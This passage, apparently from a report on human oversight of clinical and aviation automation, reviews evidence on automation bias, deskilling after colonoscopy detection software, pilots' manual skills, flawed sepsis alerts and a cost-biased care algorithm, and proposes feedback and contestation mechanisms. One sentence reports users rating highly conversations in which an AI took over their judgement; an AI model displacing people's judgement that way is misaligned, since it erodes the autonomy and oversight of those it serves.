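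Omission errors seem the most likely to carry over, because they depend more on attention than on subject matter. Suppose a hospital uses software to search patients' records for ethical problems, such as a missing consent form or a dispute between relatives. Nurses may start to look less closely at patients whose records raise no alert. But the records may not mention that a husband answers every question for his wife. The display should therefore list what the software has checked, for example "consent form present", instead of showing a general message such as "no ethical concerns".

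Explanations are riskier in moral matters than in reading scans, because a nurse weighing an argument for restraining a patient has no image to check it against. Even brief reasons from a supposed AI swayed people in Venerina and colleagues' experiment. The software would be safer if it presented facts that someone can verify, such as what the patient said about restraint last week and who heard it, and left the conclusion to the staff.

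The same approach could help the son who has to decide whether his unconscious mother would have wanted a ventilator. The hospital could ask him to write down what he thinks before it shows him a predictor's estimate. He would then have his own view to compare with the estimate, and if he changed his mind he could tell his sister why. The software should not pass his view to the model, which might just agree with him. Keeping a user's view out completely may be difficult, because a description of a moral problem often reveals what the writer thinks, as when a doctor types "the family is being unrealistic."

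Researchers could test such designs without first settling what the right decision is. They could write cases that each contain a fact experienced clinicians agree is morally important, such as that the patient signed a consent form while heavily sedated. The AI's advice would leave that fact out. Some clinicians would see the advice first, some would write down their own view before seeing it, and some would get questions instead of advice. The researchers could count how many in each group noticed the missing fact, even if the clinicians disagreed about what to do.

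## Keeping professionals able to work without the machine

Hospitals also need to know how well clinicians work when the software is off, because software fails, doctors move to hospitals that don't have it, and somebody has to notice what it misses. An experienced doctor may lose a skill through lack of practice but can probably recover it by practicing again. A trainee who has always worked with the software may never acquire the skill and would have to learn it from scratch. A profession may also decide that nobody needs the skill any more and stop teaching it, in which case it may not see the loss as a problem.

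Most of the direct evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor passes a camera through the large bowel to look for growths. The doctor removes growths called adenomas because they can turn into cancer. A doctor's adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which she finds at least one adenoma. Patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later. Detection software analyses the video as the doctor works and marks anything that looks like a growth.

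### The Polish study

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced AI software for colonoscopy in late 2021. The software then came on automatically on some days and stayed off on others, so the doctors still did some examinations unaided. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they had almost 28 years' experience on average.

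The researchers compared 795 unaided examinations from the three months before the software arrived with 648 from the three months after. The detection rate fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The true fall could plausibly be between 1.6 and 10.5 percentage points.

A before-and-after comparison can't separate the effect of the software from the effects of other changes in the same period. On 1 January 2022 Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme, and the centres used the freed capacity to see more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations, including those with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. Busier doctors may have looked less carefully, but the researchers had no record of how long they spent looking.

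The mix of patients also changed. More were men, who tend to have more adenomas, but the patients were also slightly younger, and younger people tend to have fewer. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for sex and for whether patients were 60 or older. They could not fully adjust for why the doctor had ordered the examination, because they did not know the reason in more than a third of cases.

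Chance may also have contributed. The two centres with the highest initial rates had the largest falls, as one would expect if those rates had been unusually high by luck.

The detection rate with the software on was a puzzling 25.3%, higher than the unaided rate in the same period but lower than the unaided rate before the software arrived. Perhaps the later patients had fewer adenomas, in which case part of the fall has nothing to do with skill. Or the doctors may have become less attentive even with the software's help. The study had no comparison group of doctors who never used the software, so it could not distinguish between these explanations.

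If the software did cause the fall, "deskilling" may be the wrong word. Doctors with decades of experience are unlikely to forget within three months what an adenoma looks like. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the doctors became less motivated, less focused and less responsible when working without AI. A missed adenoma harms the patient either way, but the cause affects the remedy, since a doctor whose attention has slipped may not need retraining.

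### Two studies that found no decline

A three-year study at a hospital in Yokohama, Japan, reached a different result. Misawa, Kudo and colleagues presented it at a conference as *Impact of Computer-Aided Detection on Endoscopists' Learning Curve for Adenoma Detection* (2025), and Okumura and colleagues published the full paper. The hospital installed detection software in half of its examination rooms and divided patients equally between rooms with and without it. The researchers then matched patients by age, sex, reason for the examination and quality of bowel preparation, which left 4,712 for analysis.

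Doctors found adenomas in 40.5% of examinations with the software and 32.4% without it. To check for a loss of skill, the researchers tracked the doctors' results in rooms without the software, in blocks of 50 examinations. Doctors who had started with detection rates of at least 25% got better at unaided examinations. The others did not change much, and neither group declined.

An editorial on the study, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls this reassuring but points out that it took place at one hospital, included no beginners, and had developers of the software on the research team. Doctors may also improve over three years anyway, so their results could have risen even if the software had slowed this improvement.

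*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors in Norway through 5,013 colonoscopies, before they had AI software, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The study measured the share of examinations that found a growth of at least 5 millimetres, whether or not it was an adenoma. Among the seven less experienced doctors, the rate rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with the software and was 36.3% afterwards. Among the six experienced doctors, it stayed between 26.7% and 28.3%. After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group was clearly better or worse at the end than at the beginning.

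| | Budzyń and colleagues | Misawa and colleagues | Pedersen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country and period | Poland, six months | Japan, three years | Norway, three and a half years |
| Doctors | 19, all experienced | No beginners | 13, of whom 7 less experienced |
| When they worked unaided | On some days, while using AI on others | In some rooms, while using AI in others | After losing access to AI |
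| Unaided detection | Fell | Rose or stayed level | No clear change |
| Main weakness | Patients and workload changed at the same time | Doctors may have improved anyway | Three of the less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase |

Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the fall in the Polish study was real but temporary, disappearing once doctors stop using the software. This would reconcile the Polish and Norwegian results, but it doesn't explain the Japanese one, because those doctors were also still using the software in other rooms. Together, the three studies don't establish that detection software makes experienced doctors permanently worse. A temporary lapse of attention remains possible, and the studies provide very little evidence about beginners.

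### A large gain, with the loss unmeasured

The strongest recent evidence of benefit from computer-aided detection software comes from hospitals for American military veterans. Dominitz, Gawron and McKee (2026), in *Impact of Availability of Computer-Aided Detection Devices on Adenoma Detection During Colonoscopy*, used data on more than 334,000 colonoscopies to compare 42 randomly selected facilities that received the software with 97 that did not. The adenoma detection rate rose from 50.7% to 54.9% where doctors had the software and fell from 51.8% to 51.1% where they didn't.

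Doctors at every initial skill level improved, according to GI & Hepatology News' *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds*. Of the 124 doctors who answered a survey, about three quarters used the software in more than 80% of screening and follow-up examinations, and a quarter worried about relying on it too much.

The study did not test the doctors with the software turned off, and Dominitz and colleagues say the software's effect on doctors' skills remains undetermined. Dominitz told GI & Hepatology News that the veterans' health service had decided to buy the software for all its facilities. The results seem to justify that decision, but it also removes the best comparison group for a later study of lost skill, doctors working without the software.

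### When the gain outweighs the loss

Suppose doctors have a detection rate of *B* before the software arrives. With the software on, the rate is *g* points higher, and with it off, the rate is now *d* points lower than it used to be. If the software is available in a fraction *p* of examinations, the average is

*B* + *pg* − (1 − *p*)*d*.

This is higher than *B* only if

*p* > *d* / (*g* + *d*).

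In the Polish study, the detection rate in examinations done without the software fell by 6 percentage points after clinicians had begun using it. Sánchez reports two randomised trials in which the software raised the detection rate, from 40.4% to 54.8% in one (14.4 points) and from 20.3% to 29.1% in the other (8.8 points). On these figures, the software would have to be available in more than 29% of examinations, using the first trial's gain, or 41%, using the second's, for the overall detection rate to be higher than before it was introduced.

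Other sources give smaller gains. *Comparative Performance of Artificial Intelligence‐Based Computer‐Aided Detection Systems for Colorectal Polyps*, which pooled 48 trials, estimates that the brand of software used in Poland multiplies the detection rate by 1.26. That would raise a starting rate of 28.4% by about 7.4 percentage points. In routine practice, *Exploring the influence of endoscopist characteristics and artificial intelligence on adenoma detection* found a detection rate of 29.5% with AI and 27.3% without.

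| Source of the gain | Gain in points (*g*) | Availability needed if *d* = 6 |
|---|---|---|
| First trial reported by Sánchez | 14.4 | 29% |
| Second trial reported by Sánchez | 8.8 | 41% |
| Pooled trials of the brand used in Poland | 7.4 | 45% |
| Routine practice | 2.2 | 73% |
| The Polish study itself | −3.1 | No level is enough |

Every row except the last combines a loss from one group of doctors with a gain from another group, who used different equipment on different patients, so these rows illustrate the tradeoff but don't predict what a particular hospital will experience. The last row uses only the Polish doctors, whose detection rate with AI was 25.3%. Even if they had used AI for every patient, their average would have stayed below the original 28.4%. But if the later patients had fewer adenomas, the true loss was smaller than 6 points and the software may have helped.

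Budzyń and colleagues also point out that a trial may exaggerate the gain over doctors' original performance. Doctors in a trial often use the software for some patients and not for others, so if using it makes them worse at unaided examinations, the trial compares AI with doctors who have already declined. In that case the software has to be available in more than *d*/*g* of examinations, where *g* is the gain measured in the trial. The thresholds for the two trials would rise to about 42% and 68%.

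The veterans' study largely avoids both problems. Its control facilities did not receive the software, and its results include examinations in which doctors had the software but didn't use it. The facilities with the software improved by about five points relative to the control facilities, so any loss in their unaided examinations was too small to cancel the benefit.

Even when the average detection rate improves, patients examined without the software may be worse off than before. A hospital that can afford the software in only half its rooms should therefore check whether detection has fallen in the other half.

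### What pilots keep and what they lose

Airlines have worried about the same problem for longer. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots averaged almost 18,000 flying hours, most of them in highly automated aircraft. The researchers separated reading the instruments and moving the controls from the mental work of keeping track of the flight.

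The pilots still handled the aircraft fairly well and most of their mistakes were small, although only two of them ever practised with both the autopilot and the flight director (the display that shows a pilot how to steer) turned off.

The pilots had much more trouble keeping track of the flight. Without the flight computer and its map, they had to navigate by radio beacons and a paper chart, a skill they had all learned but no longer practised. They could operate the equipment, but often failed to check the chart, work out where they were and decide what came next. Three descended below the minimum safe height for the approach. Only one of the 16 completed the arrival, approach and climb away from the runway without a significant error.

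The researchers also made instruments fail, after secretly disabling the system that would have alerted the pilots. The pilots nearly always noticed that something was wrong, but they often didn't find out what. When one altimeter gave a false reading, five of the 16 never compared it with the others in the cockpit, and all five strayed from their assigned altitude. When all the airspeed readings became unreliable, as on Air France 447, 15 pilots came close enough to a stall to trigger the warning, and half of them triggered it at least four times.

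A researcher asked the pilots roughly every two minutes during the flights what they were thinking about. Those whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors. Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots who follow what the computer is doing may keep their navigation skills, while those who leave it to work alone lose them. This is plausible, but pilots who are less attentive by temperament might also make more errors without having lost any skill. The study tested each pilot only once, so it can't show how good they had been before.

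Casner and colleagues describe an older experiment that did measure change over time. In 1971, Mengelkoch and two colleagues trained pilots to a high standard, kept them from flying for four months and tested them again. The pilots still controlled the aircraft well, but they were much worse at remembering procedures and keeping track of the flight.

### Guidance for pilots, and whether practice works

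American guidance now covers both kinds of skill. The FAA's *Flightpath Management* (2022) recommends that airlines encourage pilots to fly by hand on suitable flights, sometimes for the whole departure and arrival, and to practise with different combinations of automatic systems switched off. The captain should decide when this is safe, based on weather, traffic, fatigue and the crew's experience. Airlines should also ensure pilots on long flights with extra crew get enough time at the controls.

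This advice is not binding, though separate rules require airline pilots to practise certain tasks by hand in training, including flying when airspeed readings are unreliable. EASA, the European regulator, also has voluntary advice, which asks airlines to balance the use of automation against the need to keep manual skills.

The FAA advises against fixed quotas, such as ten hours of hand-flying a month, unless scientific evidence supports them. That is sensible, but it leaves airlines without a figure for how much practice is enough. RASG-PA's *Manual Flight Operations* (2024) reports wide agreement in a survey of 5,650 people that pilots can lose manual skills without regular practice, but the survey did not measure anyone's flying.

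The evidence that practice helps is stronger for handling the aircraft than for diagnosing problems. Haslbeck and Hoermann's *Flying the Needles* (2016), a simulator study of airline pilots, found that recent practice predicted manual flying skill better than total experience did. But in Casner and colleagues' study, the seven pilots who said they sometimes practised dealing with puzzling instruments did no better when the instruments failed. With so few pilots, the study could easily have missed a real benefit. Or their airlines may have rehearsed the same few failures each time, which would not prepare pilots for new ones. The FAA recommends surprise scenarios because a pilot can learn to pass a familiar exercise without becoming better at flying in general.

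### Unaided work and unaided tests in hospitals

Several doctors have proposed similar measures for colonoscopy. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a letter about the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) recommend scheduled work with the software off, either on patients or in simulation. They also want hospitals to monitor results with AI separately from results without it. In their reply, the Polish researchers say their study was meant to generate hypotheses and that the next step is rigorous trials.

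Doctors may miss more problems in scheduled unaided cases. Suppose a hospital does 1,000 colonoscopies a year and switches the software off for 100 of them. If the software raises the adenoma detection rate by 8.8 percentage points, as in the second trial Sánchez reports, doctors will find adenomas in about nine fewer patients. If it raises the rate by only 2.2 points, they will find them in about two fewer. The 100 patients would bear a small risk so that their doctors could treat other people better, and the hospital ought to tell them.

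Unaided cases may also not be enough. The Polish doctors' detection rate fell even though they did almost half of their later examinations without AI, while the Japanese doctors, who also worked both with and without it, had no such decline. If the problem is inattention, switching the software off may help less than reminding doctors that it won't be checking for adenomas that day.

A hospital could reduce the loss of skill by running the software silently while the doctor examines a section of the bowel on her own. The software would then show her anything she had missed that it had marked, so that she could look again before moving on. She would get practice and immediate feedback, and the patient would still benefit from the software. The idea is the same as asking radiologists for their opinion before showing them the AI's. This way of using the software would take longer, and none of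 these studies tested it.

Separate monitoring works better for a hospital than for an individual doctor. A doctor who finds adenomas in 25% of 100 unaided examinations could have a true rate from about 17% to 34%. A hospital would need roughly 800 examinations from each period to reliably detect a fall from 28.4% to 22.4%, and most doctors would take years to do that many. The Norwegian study shows how misleading small numbers can be. Three of the experienced doctors got better and three got worse, although the group as a whole hardly changed.

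A standard test would measure individuals more fairly. Every doctor could watch the same recorded examinations and mark any adenomas she saw. Some recordings should contain none, so that doctors could not score well by marking everything, and the set would have to change from year to year. But people try harder in a test than on a busy afternoon, so a good score would show that a doctor still has the skill but not that she uses it. The hospital would also need its routine results.

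### Trainees who may never learn

The evidence about experienced doctors may not apply to trainees. The pilots in Casner and colleagues' study learned to fly by hand before they relied on automation, and the researchers warn that their reassuring result about hand-flying may not hold for pilots who never mastered it.

Dominitz asks whether trainees will learn to look for the software's green boxes instead of growths. An editorial published with the veterans' study raises a similar concern, that the software could become a crutch that hides a trainee's weaknesses until somebody takes it away (described in Calafiore, 2026, *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels*).

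*Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy Improves Adenoma Detection by Trainee and Less-Experienced Endoscopists* reports that, in trials, trainees find more adenomas when they use the software. But they could find more without learning anything, just as a driver can follow a satnav every day without learning the route.

One small study points the other way. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that doctors who had trained with the software later did better when they worked independently than doctors who had trained without it. Software that shows trainees growths they would have missed could plausibly teach them what to look for. But there were only six doctors, and they were not assigned to the two kinds of training at random, so the better group may have been better from the start.

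In another letter on the Polish study, Asaf Levartovsky and Uri Kopylov recommend regular AI-free sessions for trainees and formal assessments of competence. Trainees could reasonably learn the basics unaided, then use the software, and pass an unaided test before working without supervision. The Norwegian results fit this order, since the less experienced doctors had all done at least 100 colonoscopies before the study and showed no clear loss afterwards. But the results don't show that the order matters, because nobody in the study began with AI.

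A hospital could test whether trainees need a stage without AI by randomly assigning half to use the software from their first day and half to use it only after an unaided stage. All would take the same unaided test at the end of training. If the first group did just as well, the unaided stage would deprive patients of the software's help without improving trainees' unaided performance.

### Giving up a skill on purpose

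Some lost skills are not worth saving. Surgeons used to treat many stomach ulcers by cutting the nerves that stimulate acid or by removing part of the stomach. Drugs that reduce acid, and the discovery that a bacterium causes many ulcers, made these planned operations rare, and few young surgeons now learn to do them well. Surgeons who are not worried by this loss argue that the skill disappeared because patients stopped needing it, and that training time is better spent on operations patients still need.

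Van de Sande and colleagues prefer the term "skill reallocation" for what happens when doctors use AI, because a doctor who spends less effort spotting growths can spend more on exposing the whole lining of the bowel and deciding what to do about what she finds. They think this becomes unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the abilities people need when the software is unavailable or misleading.

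Gallbladder surgery shows why that condition matters. Surgeons now remove most gallbladders through small incisions, using a camera, so trainees see few open operations. Unlike ulcer drugs, which removed the need for an old skill, this keyhole method only made the need less common. A surgeon may still have to switch to open surgery mid-operation when there is heavy bleeding or the anatomy is unclear. The few open operations that remain are then the difficult ones, as Bainbridge warned about automated plants.

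Finding adenomas unaided is closer to the gallbladder case for now. If the software breaks down, the hospital can usually postpone a routine colonoscopy, so losing doctors' unaided skill as a backup is not a disaster in itself. But doctors also need a trained eye while the software is running. In the veterans' study, the software did not improve the detection of sessile serrated lesions, a flatter kind of growth that can also lead to cancer, so doctors still have to find these themselves.

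Before a hospital lets staff give up a skill, it should check whether anyone needs that skill to catch the machine's mistakes, and whether patients can safely wait when the machine fails. If the skill is still needed but only rarely, a few specialists might maintain it, as long as one of them can arrive in time. The hospital should make this decision openly, because otherwise it may discover during a breakdown that everyone assumed someone else still knew what to do.

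### Practising moral skill

A nurse may work with software that searches patients' records for ethical problems or recommends when to restrain a confused patient. If Vallor is right that people acquire moral skill through practice, the nurse will still need occasions to judge for herself. Some hospitals already provide these through ethics rounds, in which staff meet, often with an ethicist, to discuss a difficult case from their own ward. Moral case deliberation is a more structured version, in which a trained facilitator helps the group set out the facts, the conflicting values and the reasons for each course of action.

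These meetings give staff practice in weighing reasons and explaining a decision to people who disagree. They give less practice in noticing a moral problem, because someone has already brought it to the meeting. The pilots' results suggest that this gap could be important, since the pilots found it easier to operate the equipment than to keep track of the situation and realise that something had to be done. Moral skill may or may not fade in the same way, but it also depends on keeping track of a situation when nobody has pointed out a problem.

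A programme that trains moral skill could include ordinary-looking cases as well as difficult ones. Nurses might watch a recorded conversation in which a patient agrees to an operation while her husband answers most of the questions, and then write down what, if anything, concerns them. Some recordings should contain no problem, or the nurses will learn to find one every time. They would see what the software had flagged and compare notes with colleagues only after writing their own answers.

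The other measures for colonoscopy carry over fairly well:

- On some real cases, staff would write down their own judgement before they saw the software's recommendation.
- New nurses would handle straightforward cases themselves, with an experienced colleague, before they began to supervise the software's decisions.
- Once or twice a year, staff would take an unaided test with unfamiliar cases, scored on what they noticed and how well they explained their decisions.
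- The group would return to old cases after a few months to hear how the patient and family had fared, since a discussion that ends with a decision teaches nobody whether it was a good one.

The evidence for such a programme is weak. Evaluations of ethics rounds and moral case deliberation have relied heavily on participants' own reports. Participants often say the discussions helped them understand a case or their colleagues' views, which is useful, especially on a ward where people disagree. But nurses who value the discussions may still fail to notice when a patient is frightened.

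A hospital could test the programme before spending much on it. It could introduce ethics rounds on some wards, chosen at random, add the unlabelled cases on others, and leave the rest unchanged. All the nurses would use the same software at work and take the same unaided test a year later. If the rounds improved nurses' ability to explain problems but not to notice them, the hospital would know to add practice in noticing. It would also have to give staff paid time to attend, because nurses will reasonably stay on the ward if no one is covering their patients.

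## Collecting feedback and correcting the system in use

A nurse with well-practised judgement can tell when a program's advice about one patient is absurd, but she can still work beside a faulty program for years without discovering the fault. Some programs are wrong too often, or wrong more often about one group of people than another, and nobody can see an error rate by looking at a single patient. Sánchez draws this distinction in discussing a widely used program for predicting sepsis, a reaction to infection that damages the organs and can kill within days.

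### A model that missed most cases

In 2018 Epic Systems, which supplies electronic medical records to many American hospitals, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes and alerts staff when the score passes a threshold. Hundreds of hospitals adopted the model. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) tested it on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of them, and the model flagged 843 of those, a sensitivity of 33%. It flagged 6,971 stays in total, so about 12% of the flagged stays involved sepsis.

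Counts make these rates easier to grasp. Of every 100 episodes of sepsis, the model flagged 33 and missed 67. The 33 were scattered among about 275 alerts, some 242 of them false. (Each alert here stands for one flagged hospital stay. A patient whose score stayed high could set off several, so staff may have seen more.)

Doctors had already recognised and treated many of the 33. Only 7 of the 100 episodes were ones that the model flagged and doctors had not treated with antibiotics in time. Staff would therefore have had to look into about 38 alerts to find one such patient.

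When seven out of eight alerts are false, a nurse may reasonably hurry through them, but she will probably hurry past the true one as well. *Prospective evaluation of an automated method to identify patients with severe sepsis* describes an earlier alert at another hospital that produced so many false positives that clinicians disengaged from it. The 67 missed episodes produce no alert, which makes errors of omission more likely.

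A doctor's personal experience is a poor guide to how good such a model is. Suppose she treats ten patients with sepsis in a year and remembers which ones the model flagged. A model that catches a third of cases will catch at least five of her ten about 21% of the time, while one that catches 60% will catch fewer than five about 17% of the time. She can't reliably tell from ten patients which model her hospital uses, and few doctors keep such a tally.

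Epic replied that a higher threshold would reduce false positives for doctors and nurses, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. A higher threshold would do that, but it would also make the model miss even more sepsis. In IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, a news release from a University of Michigan health policy institute, one of the researchers said that Epic's own analysis was not wrong, but that it defined sepsis by billing codes, which he considered imprecise and of little clinical meaning. Later research, described in IHPI's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, found a pattern that no hospital could have found in its own records. The model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses.

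### What has changed since 2021

Epic released a second version in 2022. It uses a different statistical method, and hospitals can tune it on data from their own past patients. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested both versions on 227,091 hospital and emergency visits at four American health systems. They set each site's threshold so the model caught 60% of sepsis cases, and the second version was more accurate at every site. The counts below are calculated from the share of alerts that were correct.

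| For every 100 episodes of sepsis | Flagged | Alerts in all | False alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1, Michigan, 2018–19 | 33 | about 275 | about 242 |
| Version 1, four health systems | 60 | 430 to 860 | 370 to 800 |
| Version 2, four health systems | 60 | 230 to 460 | 170 to 400 |

The first row uses a different definition of sepsis from the other two, so only the second and third can be compared fairly. The new version roughly halves the false alerts, but most alerts are still false.

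The figures also leave out patients who developed sepsis within an hour of arriving and before a blood count was available, because the model can't score them reliably. These patients made up 10% to 30% of sepsis cases, depending on the site. If they count as missed, the second version caught about 42 of every 100 cases at Michigan, not 60.

Hospitals often silence repeated alerts for several hours to spare their staff, and Wong and colleagues recommend this. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) simulated the practice with data from three hospitals near Boston. The model became little better than chance at identifying which patients would soon develop sepsis. Many patients who later developed sepsis had set off a false alert early on, and the silent period that followed blocked the later alert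 that mattered. These hospitals had not tuned the model to their own patients, so the effect might be smaller at hospitals that have.

Tuttle and colleagues also show that the ratio of false to true alerts depends heavily on how alerts are counted. There were 6 false alerts for every true one when they counted each hospital stay once, and 24 when they checked the predictions hour by hour, which is closer to what a nurse experiences.

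A hospital can find such problems before they reach patients by running a model silently, with its scores hidden from clinicians. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) ran the second version this way for almost six months at the Mass General Brigham hospitals. The same 198,494 visits included 2,366 cases of sepsis under one standard definition and 5,832 under another, so a hospital has to choose a definition before it can count the cases a model missed.

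None of these studies shows whether the second version saves lives, though sepsis alerts can be useful. *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism* cites a study of a different system, TREWS, in which patients whose alert a clinician confirmed within three hours had a death rate 3.3 percentage points lower. The study did not randomize how quickly clinicians responded, so other differences between the patients may explain part of the lower death rate.

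Getting the corrected version into hospitals has been the slowest part of the correction. In August 2025, four years after the Michigan results, Epic reported that 95 organisations used the second version and more than 100 still used the first.

### Spending as a stand-in for illness

Counting mistakes is not enough if the model predicts the wrong thing. American hospitals and insurers run programmes that give patients with complex illnesses extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. Places are scarce, so an algorithm ranks the patients. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) audited one such algorithm used across the country.

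The algorithm predicted, without using race, how much each patient's care would cost in the following year, and the hospital treated that as a measure of how much help the patient needed. But care for Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than care for white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Obermeyer and colleagues point to poorer access to care, discrimination and lower trust in doctors as likely reasons. A Black patient therefore had to be sicker than a white patient to get the same score. At the score that qualified patients automatically, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average, compared with 3.8 for white patients.

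In a simulation, the researchers replaced healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the gap in health was gone. This raised the Black share of patients who qualified automatically from 17.7% to 46.5%.

Choosing to predict cost settles the moral question of whether scarce nursing should go to the people who will cost most or to the people who are most ill. The choice looks technical, and cost is convenient because insurers already record it. The choice can also be defended, since the programme was partly meant to save money. But once the developers had chosen cost, a hospital could use the scores without discussing who should get the nursing.

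An ordinary accuracy check would have missed the bias, because Black and white patients with the same score went on to have roughly the same health costs, which the algorithm was built to predict. The researchers found the bias only when they compared scores with illness and separated the results by race. They could do this because they had the algorithm's inputs, its predictions and the patients' later health records, which outsiders seldom get.

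As a safeguard, the hospital asked doctors to consider patients whose scores were fairly high but below the automatic cut-off. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Picking at random among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3%, and picking the sickest would have given 26.9%. Administrative rules also affected who enrolled, so these figures don't isolate the doctors' judgement. Still, people reviewing one patient at a time corrected very little of a bias that was clear in the totals.

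### How aviation learns from its mistakes

In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood what their clearance allowed. Weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had narrowly avoided the same accident on the same approach. United warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning TWA's pilots.

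The FAA responded by paying for a national reporting system, which NASA has run since 1976. American aviation now collects and acts on feedback in four steps:

1. A pilot, controller or mechanic who makes or sees a mistake sends a confidential report to NASA, which has no power to punish anyone. Analysts remove the names, look for similar reports and warn the FAA or the manufacturer of hazards. If the reporter broke a rule by accident and reported it within ten days, the FAA will generally not fine her or suspend her licence. This immunity is limited, and does not cover crimes, accidents or deliberate violations.
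2. Airlines download data from routine flights and search them for signs of trouble, such as approaches that were too fast. This finds problems that nobody noticed or wanted to report. At many airlines only one trusted person, often from the pilots' union, can link a flight to its crew, and that person asks them what happened.
3. After an accident, the NTSB investigates. It is independent of the FAA and can criticise it. The investigators look for causes and recommend changes, and leave legal liability to the courts.
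4. If an aircraft has a dangerous defect, the FAA can issue an airworthiness directive. Owners must then make the required change by a deadline or stop flying the aircraft.

Voluntary reports can explain why something happened, but they don't show how often it happens, because people choose what to report. Flight data provide that frequency, though they rarely reveal the cause. Even with both, the remedy can still be bad, as it was after the first 737 MAX crash, when airlines received a procedure that did not prevent the second.

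Medicine has copied the first step most fully. A 2005 American law lets hospitals share confidential reports of errors with patient safety organisations and largely keeps them out of court. But the reports go to many separate organisations, so patterns may be hard to see. England has a national reporting system and in 2017 set up a national body to investigate failures in care. The United States has no equivalent of the NTSB for hospitals.

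Airlines monitor continually, and routine monitoring should be easier in a hospital than in an aircraft because the medical record already stores the model's scores and the patient's outcome. But Wong and colleagues note that health systems commonly introduce sepsis tools without testing them on their own patients. The Michigan evaluation was a single check of one model.

The FDA can order a company to recall a dangerous medical device. But Epic distributed its first sepsis model as part of a records system, without FDA clearance, and hospitals did not have to replace it when it performed poorly.

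### What to record, and how it can mislead

A hospital or airline that uses an artificial agent could keep four kinds of records: overrides and the reasons for them, disagreements between people and the agent, how well people perform without the agent, and complaints from those affected. Any of these records can mislead when read without the others.

Overrides are the easiest form of feedback to count. Suppose nurses on each of two wards receive 1,000 recommendations from the software and override 20. On one ward the software was wrong 20 times and the nurses caught every mistake. On the other it was wrong 100 times, and the nurses caught 10 mistakes and rejected 10 good recommendations. Both wards have an override rate of 2%, which a manager might take as a sign that the software works well. To tell the wards apart, someone has to review a random sample of the recommendations that nurses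 accepted.

The reasons nurses give for overriding the system can also mislead. A busy nurse will pick the first item on a menu, and a nurse who fears criticism will pick the safest one or stop overriding. Experience in aviation suggests keeping these records away from the managers who decide on promotion and discipline.

Measuring a disagreement rate requires people to write down their own view before they see the machine's. If nurses initially disagree with the software in 15% of cases but override it in only 2%, they gave way in most of the cases where they disagreed. That may be wise or passive, depending on who was right, so reviewers need to check a sample of these cases as well. If the disagreement rate falls, the software may have improved, or the staff may have adopted its way of assessing cases. People and software can also make the same mistake, as the doctors and the cost algorithm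 largely did. Some disagreement is healthy on contested moral questions, such as whether to restrain a patient, so managers should not set a target for reducing it.

Unaided performance shows whether people could cope without the machine, but the mix of cases can distort this measure. If the software takes over the easy cases, staff will do worse on the rest even if they are as skilled as ever. A standard test, like the one suggested for colonoscopy, avoids this problem.

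Complaints can reveal harms that nobody thought to measure, but people complain only if they know something happened to them. A Black patient whom the algorithm ranked too low would never have heard from the programme. Confident and well-informed people also complain more, and the number of complaints may rise because a hospital has made complaining easier. Satisfaction scores are no substitute for complaints, since users of AI assistants gave above-average ratings to conversations in which the AI took over their judgement.

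All four records need a breakdown by group, and somebody needs the power to act on them. It would help to agree beforehand what results would lead the hospital to change the threshold or switch the system off, because after months of use there will always be a reason to wait for more data.

### Ways for affected people to object

People can measure whether an algorithm ranks patients by cost, but they have to debate whether it should. Dobbe, Krendl Gilbert and Mintz (2021), in *Hard choices in artificial intelligence*, propose making that debate part of development. They take the term "hard choice" from the philosopher Ruth Chang, who uses it for a choice between options that differ in kind, where neither is better overall but it may matter a great deal which one a person picks. In their view, no formula can settle such choices, so developers should create channels for affected people to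 dissent.

They expect hard choices at four points: deciding what the system is for and who gets a say, choosing what information it represents, choosing what it optimises and how to test that, and fitting it into an institution. If people still disagree about what the system should represent, not building it should remain an option.

Once the system is in use, people need "exit", the ability to withdraw without suffering for it, and "voice", regular chances to propose changes and hear what became of them. A hospital patient can hardly withdraw from sepsis scoring and may be too ill to object, so voice would have to come from patients' representatives who see the results for all patients. Dobbe and colleagues call the framework a conceptual depiction and leave its application to later work. They report no test of whether such channels change a system or make it safer.

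Aijaz (2024), in *Contesting Artificial Moral Agents*, offers a checklist for challenging an artificial moral agent. Suppose such a machine decides not to call for help when a care-home resident stops moving. Her daughter could object on any of five grounds:

- ethical: it gave her mother's privacy too much weight against her safety;
- epistemological: it had the facts wrong and took a fall for a nap;
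- explainable: it can't give an intelligible reason;
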